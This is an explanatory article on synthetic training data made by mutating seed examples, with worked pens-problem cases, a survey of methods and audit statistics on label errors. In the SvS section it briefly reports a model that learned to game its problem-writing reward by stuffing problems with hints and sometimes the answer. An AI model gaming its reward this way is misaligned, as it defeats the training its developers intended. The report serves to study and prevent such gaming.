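# Synthetic training data made by mutating seed examples: label error and distribution narrowing

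## Seed examples, mutations and labels

Synthetic training data is data for training a machine-learning model that is generated by a program or another model instead of by people. In one common method, a developer starts with a small set of checked examples, changes each one in controlled ways, and attaches an answer to every changed version. This can turn a hundred examples into ten thousand, but the answers may be incorrect, and the larger set may cover little more than the original hundred did.

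A *seed* is a checked example with its correct label. The *label* is the output that a training example teaches, such as the class "positive review", the final answer to a sum, or a working program. A *mutation operator* is the rule, program or model prompt that turns a seed into a changed example, called a *variant*. A seed and all its variants form a *family*. The word "mutation" comes from software engineering, where testers alter a program on purpose to see whether its tests catch the change. *Learning from Mutants* (2026) applies this idea to training data, with 26 operators that damage the proof annotations of programs known to be correct. The verifier can label each variant because the original program passes, so a failure after the change must come from the change.

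The developer chooses seeds, mutates them, labels the variants, runs them through a *filter* (an automatic check that keeps or rejects each one), and trains a model on what is left. The model that generates or labels the data is the *teacher*, and the model that trains on it is the *student*. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a capable teacher produces data for a smaller student. One model can also be both teacher and student.

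*Hermes* (2026), which trains models on mathematical reasoning, began with 903 seed problems and generated 1,141 new ones from them. Only 708 passed a check that they were solvable, and 500 went into training. *CPU-ARC* (2026), a system for reusing a model's reasoning on ordinary processors, started with a few thousand records of real requests, too few for reliable fine-tuning. It asked a teacher model, Claude Opus 4.5, for about ten variants of each record, with the instructions kept word for word and only the question or data changed. In a second pass, the same teacher answered every variant, and its answers became the labels.

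Training usually takes one of two forms. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains an existing model to reproduce given outputs, so the student copies the label and often a worked solution leading to it. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the student writes its own answers and earns a reward when one matches a reference answer or passes a test. For a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who work on such training tasks. They explain that common algorithms of this type learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, so the student learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score.

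### A problem about pens

One seed example is the question "Pens cost £2 for 3; what do 12 pens cost?" Its label is £8, because 12 pens make four packs at £2 each. The simplest mutation operator swaps one number for another.

| Change to the seed | Label attached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 becomes 15 | £10 | Valid variant: five packs at £2 |
| 12 becomes 15 | £8, copied from the seed | Sound question, wrong label |
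| 12 becomes 13 | £8.67 or £10 | Ambiguous: £8.67 pro rata, £10 if the shop will not split a pack |
| "for 3" becomes "for 0" | Any | Impossible: the question has no answer |

All but the first row are cases of *label error*, which means any mismatch between an example and its label, including examples that have no correct label. The problem in the third row is harder to spot because the question looks normal. A labelling program that multiplies the count by two-thirds returns £8.67 for 13 pens, while one that rounds up to whole packs returns £10. The two programs give the same price only when the count is a multiple of three. If the operator picks counts evenly from 1 to 999, they give the same price for 333 questions and different prices for 666, so two-thirds of the variants are ambiguous even though the seed is good. Restricting the operator to multiples of three removes the ambiguity,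 but someone has to notice that the restriction is needed.

Under supervised fine-tuning on the 13-pen variant, the student learns to produce £8.67. Under reinforcement learning with £8.67 as the reference answer, a student that reasons about whole packs and answers £10 gets no reward.

If the count stays at 12 and only the price changes, from £3 for 3 to £4 for 3 and so on through a thousand prices, every label is right, because the answer is always four times the price of a pack. But a student trained on all thousand has practised only one procedure. It has seen no discounts, no change from a £20 note, and no choice between a small pack and a large one. This is *distribution narrowing*, which means that the training set covers fewer kinds of example than the task contains, or gives some kinds too little weight. *Coverage* measures the first of these problems. It is the share of the task's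 examples whose kind appears in the training set. If pack-price questions make up 2% of the word problems a student will meet, coverage is 2% with the seed alone and still 2% with its thousand variants added.

The same family can also make a test score misleading. If 900 of the price variants go into the training data and the other 100 into the test data, a high score shows only that the student can repeat the procedure with a new price. A *split by seed* avoids this by putting each family entirely in either the training data or the test data.

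### Notation

Call the seeds s₁ to sₙ, and write K(x | s) for the probability that the mutation operator turns seed s into the example x. If the developer picks a seed at random, each with equal chance, and mutates it once, the probability of getting x is

Q(x) = (1/n) · [K(x | s₁) + K(x | s₂) + … + K(x | sₙ)].

Q is the generated distribution. The task distribution P gives the probability of encountering x when the student is in use. If the pens problem is the only seed and a thousand prices are equally likely, Q assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to each price variant and zero to everything else, whereas P covers every sort of word problem. Some methods put several seeds in the teacher's prompt. K then depends on the whole group of seeds, and the average is over groups.

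Each example x also has a label y. A label error is a wrong y for a given x, and the label error rate is the total probability under Q of examples whose label is wrong or that have no correct label. Distribution narrowing concerns only x, and occurs when Q assigns zero or far too little probability to parts of P. Either problem can occur without the other. The price operator makes no label errors but covers almost none of P. A teacher told to write any shopping problem may produce a wide variety of problems but get many of the answers wrong.

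The remedies differ too. A better solver corrects labels but does not change Q. Generating more variants brings the training set closer to Q, which does not help if Q is far from P. A filter can remove examples or lower their weight, but it cannot supply examples where Q is zero. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), which tested variants of hard mathematics problems, argues that filtering after generation can adjust the difficulty of the problems that survive but cannot turn a shallow variant into a new problem.

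The formula is older than language-model data. In *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000), Chapelle, Weston and colleagues proposed replacing each training point with a small probability distribution around it and averaging the distributions, which is the same sum with K as the distribution. They kept the label fixed within each distribution. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues note in *mixup* (2017) that this type of data augmentation assumes that nearby examples share a class. Tilting a photograph of a cat by five degrees leaves its label correct, but changing 12 pens to 15 in a problem about their total cost changes the answer, so arithmetic variants need fresh labels.

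Chapelle and colleagues also considered what happens when the generated distribution approximates P badly. They argued that a learner limited to a small set of functions may still do well, because the limits keep it from fitting the flaws in the data, but that a learner that can fit almost anything needs a good approximation. They said they had no full theory of this, and they were writing long before anyone fine-tuned a pretrained language model, which brings a great deal of knowledge from pretraining. Such a model can still fit almost anything, so by their reasoning the gap between Q and P should matter.

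### From road images to instructions

Developers made variants by rule for decades before language models could write them. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes a van at Carnegie Mellon University steered by a neural network that was trained on a human driver's steering. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the training data had no examples of how to recover after drifting to one side. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted and rotated each camera image to create 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side or turned by up to 6 degrees. It then recomputed the steering direction for each new image, assuming that the right correction would bring the van back to the point the driver had been steering towards.

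Pomerleau also encountered narrowing. A long straight stretch of road near the end of training could make the network forget what it had learned about curves. He therefore kept a store of 200 training images in which each new image replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so that a run of straight road could not displace the images of curves.

Text came later and proved harder to change by rule. Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, made variants of sentences in four ways: replacing words with synonyms, inserting a synonym at random, swapping two words, and deleting words. Each variant kept the original sentence's class label. Across five classification tasks, average accuracy rose by 3 percentage points with 500 training sentences and by 0.8 points with the full datasets. Heavy editing lowered accuracy, probably because a sentence with many words replaced no longer means the same thing.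 Wei and Zou recommended 16 variants per sentence for a training set of 500 sentences, but on larger sets more than four brought no benefit. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, observe that rules like these seldom introduce a new way of saying something. Researchers turned to generative models for more variety.

Two projects in December 2022 set the pattern for the language-model version. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked instance. At every step they prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to write new instructions based on eight from the pool, six written by people and two by the model. The model then produced inputs and outputs for each new instruction. To limit repetition, they added a new instruction to the pool only if its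 ROUGE-L score against every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data, so teacher and student were the same model. On 119 tasks it had not trained on, its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. Human ratings on a separate set of practical requests improved as the data grew, but only slightly after 16,000 instructions. Wang and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite the outputs, leaving the instructions and inputs unchanged. A model trained on the rewritten set did 10% better, which suggests that at this size the quality of the labels limited the student more than the number of instructions did.

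In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) used only 15 seed examples, which took about an hour of human work. They showed a model three examples at a time and had it write a fourth. They sampled the model's words at random when generating questions, for variety, and took the likeliest word at each step when generating answers, for accuracy. This gave 68,478 examples. They then had a model reword the instructions while keeping the inputs and outputs the same, which expanded the dataset to 240,670. Most of the added examples rephrase existing tasks, which may well help a student model cope with different wordings but adds no new kinds of task.

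Neither project mutates seeds in the strict sense of the pens problem, since the model writes a new task after seeing several old ones. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) call this type of method "seed expansion" and include both Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct in it. Evol-Instruct has a model rewrite instructions into harder ones. They also name narrowing as a risk when the seeds or prompts vary too little. Labels were a weakness from the start. In hand checks of 200 examples from each of the two 2022 datasets, more than two in five had faults.

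### Why developers use variants

The main reason for mutating seed examples is that good examples are expensive. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed said a single reinforcement-learning task costs between $200 and $2,000, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. One founder said the biggest bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling, and that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

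Model-written examples cost far less than human-labelled ones, even at older prices. Nadăs and colleagues reproduce a comparison for 3,000 film-review sentences with sentiment labels, in which human labelling cost $221 to $300 and took about 1,000 minutes, while generation by GPT-3 cost $14.37 and took 46 minutes. But a classifier trained on 6,000 GPT-3 sentences reached only 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on 3,000 human-labelled sentences. Models and prices have changed a lot since then, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but may not reflect its current size.

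Some researchers also doubt that people would produce a wider range of examples. Wang and colleagues point out that people who write instruction data tend to write popular tasks. Honovich and colleagues say that crowd workers fall into predictable habits, and judged their own generated instructions more diverse than those in the large human-written collection from which they took their 15 seeds. But Jayaraman and colleagues, citing earlier studies, warn that picking seeds at random leads to too many examples of the kinds the teacher model produces most readily. Wang and colleagues likewise expected their gains to be mostly on tasks common in the model's original training text.

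Training on an example also costs money. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. They infer that cheap, low-quality tasks may waste that money. A mislabelled variant that cost a few pence to make could also waste it.

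## Ways of mutating a seed

The mutation operator determines how far a variant can move from its seed and how the variant gets its label. An operator's *reach* is the set of examples it can produce from one seed, which in the notation above is every x for which K(x | s) > 0. When the reach is short, the variant can usually keep the seed's label or a rule can compute a new one, but with a longer reach, a model or a person normally has to solve the new problem to label it.

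### Rewording and new settings

The mildest operators change only how an example is presented. They reword its sentences, reorder them, or change the setting, for example by replacing pens with tins of soup. The task stays the same, so the developer copies the seed's label to the variant. Honovich and colleagues did this when they reworded their instructions and kept the original outputs.

Copying the seed's label works only if the rewrite preserves every fact that the answer depends on, and a new setting can change such a fact even when the numbers stay the same. Suppose the seed is "Petrol costs £2 for 3 litres; what do 13 litres cost?", with the label £8.67. The label is correct because a pump sells any quantity. If the mutation replaces litres of petrol with pens, the label becomes doubtful, because a shop may sell the pens only in packs of three.

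Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, point out that a separate model used to reword problems may change their meaning, so that the reference answer no longer fits. The rewordings also may not vary much, because the model is given the original problem. But rewording had some benefit. A model's answers usually become more alike during reinforcement learning, and adding 36,000 rephrased problems to a mathematics training set slowed this down, even though the rephrased problems needed much the same knowledge as the originals.

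A reworded problem may not count as new. To keep benchmark questions out of their coding data, Majumdar, Noroozi and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic Instruct*, had a model compare each generated problem with the most similar benchmark question. They told it to ignore names and small changes in word order, so a light paraphrase would count as the same question.

### New numbers and names

A template is a seed with slots in place of some of its words and numbers. The pens problem becomes "[Items] cost £[price] for [pack size]; what do [count] cost?", and the operator fills the slots at random. New names normally leave the label unchanged, but new numbers normally change it, so the developer needs a formula for the answer, here price × count ÷ pack size. A template written as a program can both draw the numbers and compute the answer.

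The number of variants grows very quickly. Twenty prices, nine pack sizes, 50 possible numbers of packs and 100 kinds of item give 900,000 questions, and the same procedure solves them all. A check for duplicates may not detect this repetition. Majumdar and colleagues' rule, for example, treats two problems as the same only if they also have the same answer, and most new prices give a new answer.

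Some draws produce a different kind of problem. The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the solutions 2 and 3. Changing the 6 to a 7 gives an equation with no real solutions, which a student has to notice instead of factorising. Such draws add the most to a training set, but a labelling formula is also most likely to fail on them, because the developer wrote it with the seed in mind. Changing a name can also change the answer, as when a new city is used in a question about the time difference between two cities.

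### Rewriting by a language model

*WizardLM* (Xu, Sun et al., 2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a language model changes the task itself. The process started from the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca dataset, which a model had generated from Self-Instruct's seed tasks, so most of the starting examples were already synthetic.

In each round, Xu and colleagues draw one of six prompts at random for every instruction. Five of the prompts make the instruction harder by asking OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to add a constraint, widen or deepen the question, replace general concepts with specific ones, require more steps of reasoning, or add input such as a table or a piece of code. The rewritten task should be only a bit harder and at most 10 to 20 words longer, because Xu and colleagues expected that a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the student generalise worse. The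 sixth prompt broadens the range of instructions by asking for a completely new one in the same domain, on a rarer topic but of similar length and difficulty. The same model then answers the new instruction, and that answer is the label.

Xu and colleagues reject a rewrite in four cases:

- The model judges that the new instruction adds nothing to the old one.
- The answer contains the word "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words, which suggests that the model could not cope.
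- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The new instruction repeats phrases from the prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

When a new instruction is rejected, the old one returns to the pool for another attempt in the next round. None of the four rules checks whether the answer is correct. Four rounds produced 250,000 instructions.

Deepening can produce problems that a template cannot. One round might add a 10% discount on orders over £5 to the pens problem, which makes the answer £7.20. The next might ask for the change from a £20 note, which is £12.80. But a round might also add a limit of ten pens per customer, which leaves the question with no sensible answer because nobody can buy 12.

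Broadening moves further from the seed, but Evol-Instruct uses it for only one rewrite in six. If every rewrite succeeds, an instruction has a (5/6)⁴ chance, or about 48%, of not being replaced by a new one in any of the four rounds. To check variety, Xu and colleagues sorted instructions into 20 clusters by meaning and plotted them. The Evol-Instruct instructions were more spread out than those in Alpaca or in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The plot is reasonable evidence of more varied topics, but it does not measure coverage.

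The word limit applies to each round, so difficulty can still build up. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (Hui, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared three rounds of Evol-Instruct run with an 8-billion-parameter model and with a 70-billion-parameter model, using a separate model to write all the answers. In the first two rounds, students trained on the smaller model's instructions performed better. In the third, a judging model rated nearly 70% of the smaller model's rewritten Alpaca instructions "very hard". Students trained on the third-round data got worse at following instructions and writing code, although they still did well at mathematics. Hui and colleagues suggest that the larger model concentrates more probability on its top choices for each next word, so its instructions vary less. The distribution K therefore depends on the teacher as well as the prompt.

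Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, adapted Evol-Instruct to programming and dropped the broadening prompt. Their five prompts ask the model to:

- add a constraint of about ten words;
- replace a common requirement with a rarer, more specific one;
- add steps of reasoning;
- include a piece of faulty code as a distraction;
- set stricter limits on running time or memory, though only occasionally.

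The last of these can easily create an impossible task. For example, a model can add a requirement that a program sort any list in time proportional to the list's length using only comparisons between items, which no program can do.

Luo and colleagues expanded about 20,000 coding tasks to about 78,000. After each round of mutation, they trained a model on all the data so far, tested it on a separate development set, and stopped when the score fell. This is a sensible guard against mutating too far, but the score can't be used to distinguish tasks that are too hard from tasks with wrong answers.

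Majumdar and colleagues combined rewriting with the Self-Instruct approach of writing new tasks from several examples. Their method, Genetic-Instruct, borrows its terms from genetic algorithms, in which *mutation* alters one parent and *crossover* combines several. They began with 512 coding questions of the kind that employers ask in interviews, and repeated these steps:

1. The system picks mutation or crossover at random, with equal probability.
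2. For mutation, it takes 100 tasks from the pool, and a model rewrites each one using one of Luo and colleagues' five prompts, chosen at random. For crossover, it shows the model three tasks as examples and asks for up to 20 new and varied ones.
3. A model writes a Python solution to each new task, and the system discards any solution that Python cannot parse.
4. A model acting as judge reads the task and its solution. It gives a short reason and then a yes or no, based on whether the code would run, seems to answer the question and is not overcomplicated.
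5. Approved pairs join the pool, and the system can pick them as parents later.

Twenty copies of this loop ran in parallel from the same seeds. Majumdar and colleagues merged the results into a generation of about 1.5 million examples, which became the starting pool for the next. The final dataset had more than 7.5 million examples, roughly 14,600 per seed. The system never runs the code. Majumdar and colleagues say that running it would be the ideal check, but that missing libraries and other obstacles make it difficult. For the main dataset, a single model, Mixtral 8x22B, wrote the tasks, solved them and judged the solutions, so it may well have approved its own mistakes.

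Mutated tasks in this system stay close to the original task. Several prompts have the model copy the original and add something to it. In the faulty-code version, the new task repeats the original, includes a solution marked as wrong, and requires a correct one, so the original task's solution would still be right. Crossover is less constrained, because a new task doesn't have to resemble any of the three examples.

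Majumdar and colleagues compared the two operations by generating 4 million examples with each and training the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each set. Average accuracy on four coding benchmarks was 66.6% with mutation alone, 66.8% with crossover alone and 68.0% with both. Mutation did better on HumanEval by 1.9 percentage points, or three of the benchmark's 164 problems, and crossover did better on MBPP. These results mildly support using both operations, but they are too close to show that crossover's longer reach made a difference.

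### Edits that change the label or break the example

A *counterfactual edit* takes a seed text and a different target label, and changes as little of the text as possible. The edit is meant to make the target label correct and the original label wrong. The review "The plot was gripping from start to finish" is positive, and replacing "gripping" with "tedious" makes it negative. Since the two reviews differ in one word, a classifier cannot get both right by relying on their length or on the word "plot". The main danger is an incomplete edit. If the review goes on to say "I have already booked to see it again", changing one word leaves a mixed review that neither label clearly fits.

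Bug injection similarly makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The label is "faulty" if the student is learning to detect faults, or the original program if it is learning to repair them.

The "faulty" label can be wrong, because some changes don't affect how the program behaves. For example, changing `i < 10` to `i != 10` has no effect in a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one. Software testers call the altered program an equivalent mutant, and no general procedure can detect every one. The repair label is still correct in these cases, because the original program is a correct answer.

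In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas deal with equivalent mutants by keeping only the changes that cause a failure. They use Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks programs against their specifications. A program with a loop usually needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. For a program that works through a list, one invariant might be that the current position is between 0 and the length of the list, inclusive. One of the 26 mutation operators changes this to "less than the length", which is false for an empty list and after the last item.

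The verifier then rejects the program. The training example's input is the damaged invariant and the error message, and its label is the original invariant. King and Koutavas discard any mutant that still passes or times out. Other operators delete parts of an invariant, change the range of a "for all" statement, copy a clause from a neighbouring loop, or introduce a syntax error. An operator can also damage an already damaged invariant, and the label is still the original.

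These labels are as reliable as the seeds, because the verifier has already accepted them. The 1,600 training programs produce many kinds of mistake but no new programs.

King and Koutavas tested a small Google model, Gemma-4-E4B, on 472 programs from the benchmark DafnyBench after removing all loop invariants. The untrained model produced invariants that verified 8.1% of the programs at the first attempt, and the best trained version reached 50.8%. Most of this gain did not require mutation. King and Koutavas also made simpler examples by deleting an invariant, and trained the model to supply it.

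| Training examples | Approximate number | Programs verified, one attempt | Programs verified, up to five attempts per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.1% | 16.5% |
| Deleted invariants | 3,000 | 44.3% | 45.6% |
| Invariants mutated once | 6,000 | 36.7% | 39.8% |
| Invariants mutated one, two or four times | 18,000 | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Deleted and mutated invariants | 21,000 | 48.1% | 50.4% |
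| Deleted and mutated invariants, larger adapter | 21,000 | 50.8% | 53.6% |

Training on deleted invariants alone accounts for 36.2 of the 42.7 percentage points gained at the first attempt. Adding the mutants contributes 3.8 points, and enlarging the adapter (the small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed) contributes 2.7. Neither of these two gains is statistically significant. With up to five attempts, the mutants add 4.8 points, which is significant. Longer training may explain part of that gain, because the combined data involved about seven times as many training steps as the deleted invariants alone.

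The split also depends on the order of the comparison. A model trained only on mutants reaches 45.8%, slightly more than one trained only on deletions, so a model seems to learn much the same thing from either type of example. The argument for mutation here is that it improves results a little without requiring more programs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, mutate theorems by removing a condition. They use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A typical seed is a proved theorem of the form "for every x, if H₁(x) and H₂(x) are true, then C(x) is true". The operator drops H₁, which leaves the claim that H₂(x) alone implies C(x). If the theorem really needed H₁, this claim is false. The new task is therefore to prove that

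there is an x for which H₂(x) is true and C(x) is false.

For example, the theorem "no even number greater than 2 is prime" becomes false without the words "greater than 2", because 2 is a counterexample. Any counterexample must violate the condition the operator removed, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. Li and colleagues use this fact in training by giving the model partial credit for proving that some x violates that condition.

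The operator takes less than a second per seed on average. It produced 88,217 candidate problems from 43,990 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Li and colleagues added theorems from three other sources, many of them intermediate steps in proofs that models had written, and ended up with about 575,000 candidates.

A problem made by dropping a condition is only a candidate, because the shortened claim may still be true. Li and colleagues first remove any condition that the seed's proof never uses, but a proof can use a condition that the theorem does not need. For example, "If an integer x is at least 1, then x² is at least x" has an easy proof that relies on x being at least 1. But x² is at least x for every integer, so removing the condition leaves no counterexample to find. When a model finds a counterexample and proves it, Lean can confirm the result. When the model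 fails, the problem may be impossible or just hard. On 3,000 candidates held back from training, Li and colleagues' trained model produced verified proofs for 54% within nine tries, so at least about half of them were sound.

Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. One seed theorem's conclusion was that a certain term of a sequence is not 523, so in a counterexample that term must equal 523. In an earlier draft, Li and colleagues mistakenly printed the target as "not 523" and accepted as correct a model's answer in which the term was 0. They thank a reader for pointing out an error in their formulation of the target.

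### A new problem from an old solution

Liang and colleagues start from a solution instead of a problem. Their method, self-play with variational problem synthesis (SvS), runs during reinforcement learning, and one model both writes the new problems and trains on them. The model tries each training problem eight times, and a problem it solves between one and four times counts as hard but solvable. For each correct solution to such a problem, the model sees the solution without the problem, infers what kind of question it answers, and writes eight new problems that could plausibly have led to it. Each new problem keeps the original answer as its label.

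The pens solution might read, "12 pens make four packs. Four packs at £2 each cost £8." A good variant would be "A stationer sells pens in packs of three for £2. How much does a teacher pay for a dozen?" The model could also write "What do four packs at £2 each cost?", which has the same answer but removes the step of working out the number of packs. If it instead asks how many packs the customer needs, the correct answer is 4 but the label is still 8.

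Liang and colleagues try to catch faulty variants by having the model attempt each new problem eight times and comparing its answers with the original problem's answer. At first, they rewarded the model for writing a problem if any attempt matched, but the model learned to fill its problems with hints and sometimes included the answer itself. They now reward a problem only if one to five of the eight attempts match. A problem is probably too easy if all eight match, and if none do, it may be unsolvable or its answer may have changed.

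This rule still lets some label errors through. Suppose a new problem is labeled 8 but the correct answer is 4. If seven attempts produce 4 and one produces 8, the single match is enough for the problem to earn a reward and enter training with the wrong label, and the seven correct attempts then count as failures.

This method can change a problem more than paraphrasing can, because the model does not see the original wording and can restructure the problem. But the new problem must have the same answer, usually reached by similar reasoning. One of Liang and colleagues' training sets, DAPO-17k, has only whole-number answers, so all of its variants have whole-number labels. The method discards new problems after each update and returns to the original set, so variants never become seeds and are always one step from a human-checked answer.

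### Reach and risk to the label

The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on how each operator works. They are not measured error rates.

| Operator | Reach from the seed | Risk to the label | Usual cause of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording or new setting | Very short: the same task in other words | Low | The rewrite changes a fact that the answer depends on |
| New numbers and names in a template | Short: the same procedure with new values | Low if a formula computes the label | A draw falls outside the formula's limits |
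| Deepening by a language model | Medium: harder versions of the same task | High | Added conditions conflict, or the model answers incorrectly |
| Broadening or crossover | Long: new tasks, often in a related area | High | The model writes both the task and its answer |
| Counterfactual edit | Short: almost the same text with another class | Medium | The rest of the text still supports the old label |
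| Bug injection | Short: the same program with new faults | Medium for "faulty", low for repair | The change does not affect what the program does |
| Mutated loop invariant, rejected by a verifier | Short: the same program with new faults in its proof | Very low | The seed's specification is itself mistaken |
| Removing a condition from a theorem | Medium: a new claim close to the theorem | High until someone proves a counterexample, then very low | The theorem did not need the condition |
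| New problem from a correct solution | Short to medium: a new question with the old answer | Medium | The new question asks for a different quantity |

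## How a variant gets its label, and how often the label is wrong

A developer can copy the seed's label to a variant, compute a new label with a program, have a teacher model predict one, or establish one with a proof or a test. A reworded pens problem can keep the seed's answer of £8. If the number of pens changes to 15, a formula gives £10. If the variant adds a discount that the formula doesn't cover, a teacher model can work out the bill. If the task is to write a program that prices pens, tests can show whether the program works. Audits of such labels have found error rates from zero to more than 40%, partly because the labelling methods differ and partly because the auditors counted different things.

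### Labels copied from the seed

Copying the seed's answer to a variant requires no new labeling, but the copied answer is wrong if the mutation changes the correct one. Copying also spreads any error in the seed's answer to every variant that receives it, and it rules out variants with new answers.

Requiring a variant to keep its seed's answer may reduce the student's performance only slightly. In *HEAPA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added new mathematics problems to the training pool during reinforcement learning and compared two ways of labelling them. In one version, the student rewrote problems it had already solved at least once and had to keep the final answer the same. In the other, it changed the numbers and a teacher supplied new answers. With one set of seeds, students averaged 51.0% on seven benchmarks when answers were kept and 51.1% when they were new. With another set,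 the averages were 42.9% and 44.0%.

Sometimes the mutation itself determines the label, as when a developer damages a correct answer and marks the result "wrong". *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) includes a blind check of 200 such labels, half "valid" and half "invalid". Human judgement matched 98% of them. In the other four, the mutation did not have the expected effect.

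### Labels computed by a program

A formula can label any number of variants, but someone has to write it. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, first posted in February 2026 and revised in November, give this job to a language model. Their main aim is to refresh mathematics benchmarks with new questions, though the same programs can also produce training data. The teacher, GPT-5, turns each seed into a specification with three parts:

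- a template, which is the question with slots for the values that can change;
- a generator, which draws values for the slots;
- an answer program, which checks that the values are allowed and computes the answer.

With the pens template, the generator draws a price, a pack size and a count. The answer program checks that the count is a multiple of the pack size and returns price × count ÷ pack size. In symbols, the generator draws values θ and the template turns them into a question x = T(θ). The answer program returns a pair (b, y) = V(θ), where y is the label and b is true if the values are allowed. The system keeps a variant only when b is true.

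The check on values matters because a formula returns a number whether or not the question makes sense. One seed, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), gives the radius R of the circle through a triangle's corners, the radius r of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and a condition that two lines are perpendicular. The answer is the product of two sides, which equals 6Rr. That is 468 for the seed's values of R = 13 and r = 6, and 420 for R = 14 and r = 5. For R = 10 and r = 6, the formula returns 360, but no such triangle exists, because r can never be more than half of R.

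Cheng and colleagues also check each specification against its seed. They feed the seed's values into the answer program, which must return the seed's known answer. This catches a program that solves the wrong problem, but one correct answer doesn't show that the formula is right for other values. The pro rata and whole-pack programs for the pens problem both return £8 for 12 pens, so both would pass.

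The system also checks that the code works on sampled values, and a language model checks each finished question for contradictions and ambiguity. When a check fails, the teacher receives a description of the failure and tries again, up to 20 times per seed. All 60 seeds from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests eventually passed, as did 89 of 100 from Beyond-AIME, a less widely used set of problems at least as hard. For the other 11, the system restated the seed. Writing the specifications cost about $11 per AIME seed, after which each further variant takes one run of a program.

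The variants described so far keep the seed's computation and change only its values, names, wording or language. Cheng and colleagues also make harder variants that change the computation, for example by replacing the right angle in the triangle problem with an angle of any size. The seed's answer can't be used to check these variants, so a model acting as judge has to pick out the program's answer from among slightly altered ones.

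### What VeRA's auditors accepted

Six auditors with PhD-level training in scientific or technical subjects solved the finished problems without seeing the code. They compared their answers with the program's and checked that each question was clear. A senior auditor settled disagreements, and the team rejected any case that stayed unresolved.

The auditors accepted all 209 new variants that kept the seed's computation. Of the 2,299 that changed it, they accepted 1,733 (75.4%) at first. The gap also appears within Beyond-AIME, where they accepted all 89 variants that kept the computation and 365 of the 500 that changed it, so harder seeds do not explain all of it. But the 89 come from seeds whose specifications had passed every automatic check, including the anchor. The harder variants, which changed the computation, had no anchor, so the audit cannot show how much of the gap comes from the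 new computation and how much from the missing anchor.

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of error that running the code could not catch. In terms of the pens problem, they look like this:

- The program mishandles a boundary between whole numbers and fractions. Suppose it uses whole-number division to count packs. It then prices 13 pens as four packs and ignores the last pen, although it still returns £8 for the seed.
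- The question has two readings and the program computes the answer to one. Suppose a customer buys 12 pens, gives half to Ann and a third to Ben, and the question asks how many are left. The answer is 2 if Ben gets a third of the original 12, but 4 if Ben gets a third of the remaining 6.
- The values make the problem trivial. If a variant adds a discount on orders over £50 and the generator draws an order of £8, the discount never applies. The label is correct, but the student gets no practice at the step that was supposed to make the problem harder.

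In all three cases the code runs normally and returns an answer, so someone has to read the question and solve it to find the fault. The auditors also rejected trivial problems with correct answers, so the share of wrong labels was probably below the 24.6% rejection rate.

Most of the rejected problems could be repaired. After the pipeline corrected the code, reworded the question or restricted the values, the auditors accepted another 454, which raised the total accepted to 95.1%.

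Acceptance was lowest, at 63.5%, for variants of olympiad problems from AMO-Bench. It fell to 54.0% when a model first generated up to five candidates per seed and picked the one it judged hardest. Cheng and colleagues also tried this selection on two other sources, and acceptance fell by 4 percentage points for Beyond-AIME and by 11 for a small set of AIME problems. A faulty problem can easily look like a hard one, so a developer who keeps the hardest variants may also be keeping those with the worst labels.

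### How much a clean audit can prove

Finding no errors in 209 variants does not mean that the error rate is zero. Suppose a share p of all labels is wrong. The chance that n independent checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 209 the limit is 1.4%. If the true error rate were higher, an audit of this size would find no errors less than one time in 20. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, so showing that fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong would take about 3,000 checks with no errors found. The formula also assumes that auditors never miss an error. If they caught only four in five errors, the limit for 209 checks would rise to 1.8%.

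The 209 checks were also not all independent. The auditors checked two variants of each AIME seed and one of each of the 89 Beyond-AIME seeds, so the variants came from 149 families. The two variants in an AIME family share an answer program. If that program is wrong for all values, both labels are wrong and the second check adds no information. Cheng and colleagues therefore also count each family once, which gives n = 149 and a limit of 2.0%. The lower limit, based on all 209 variants, is reasonable for further variants from the same programs, since the generator draws new values each time. The 2.0% limit is safer for programs the teacher has yet to write for new seeds.

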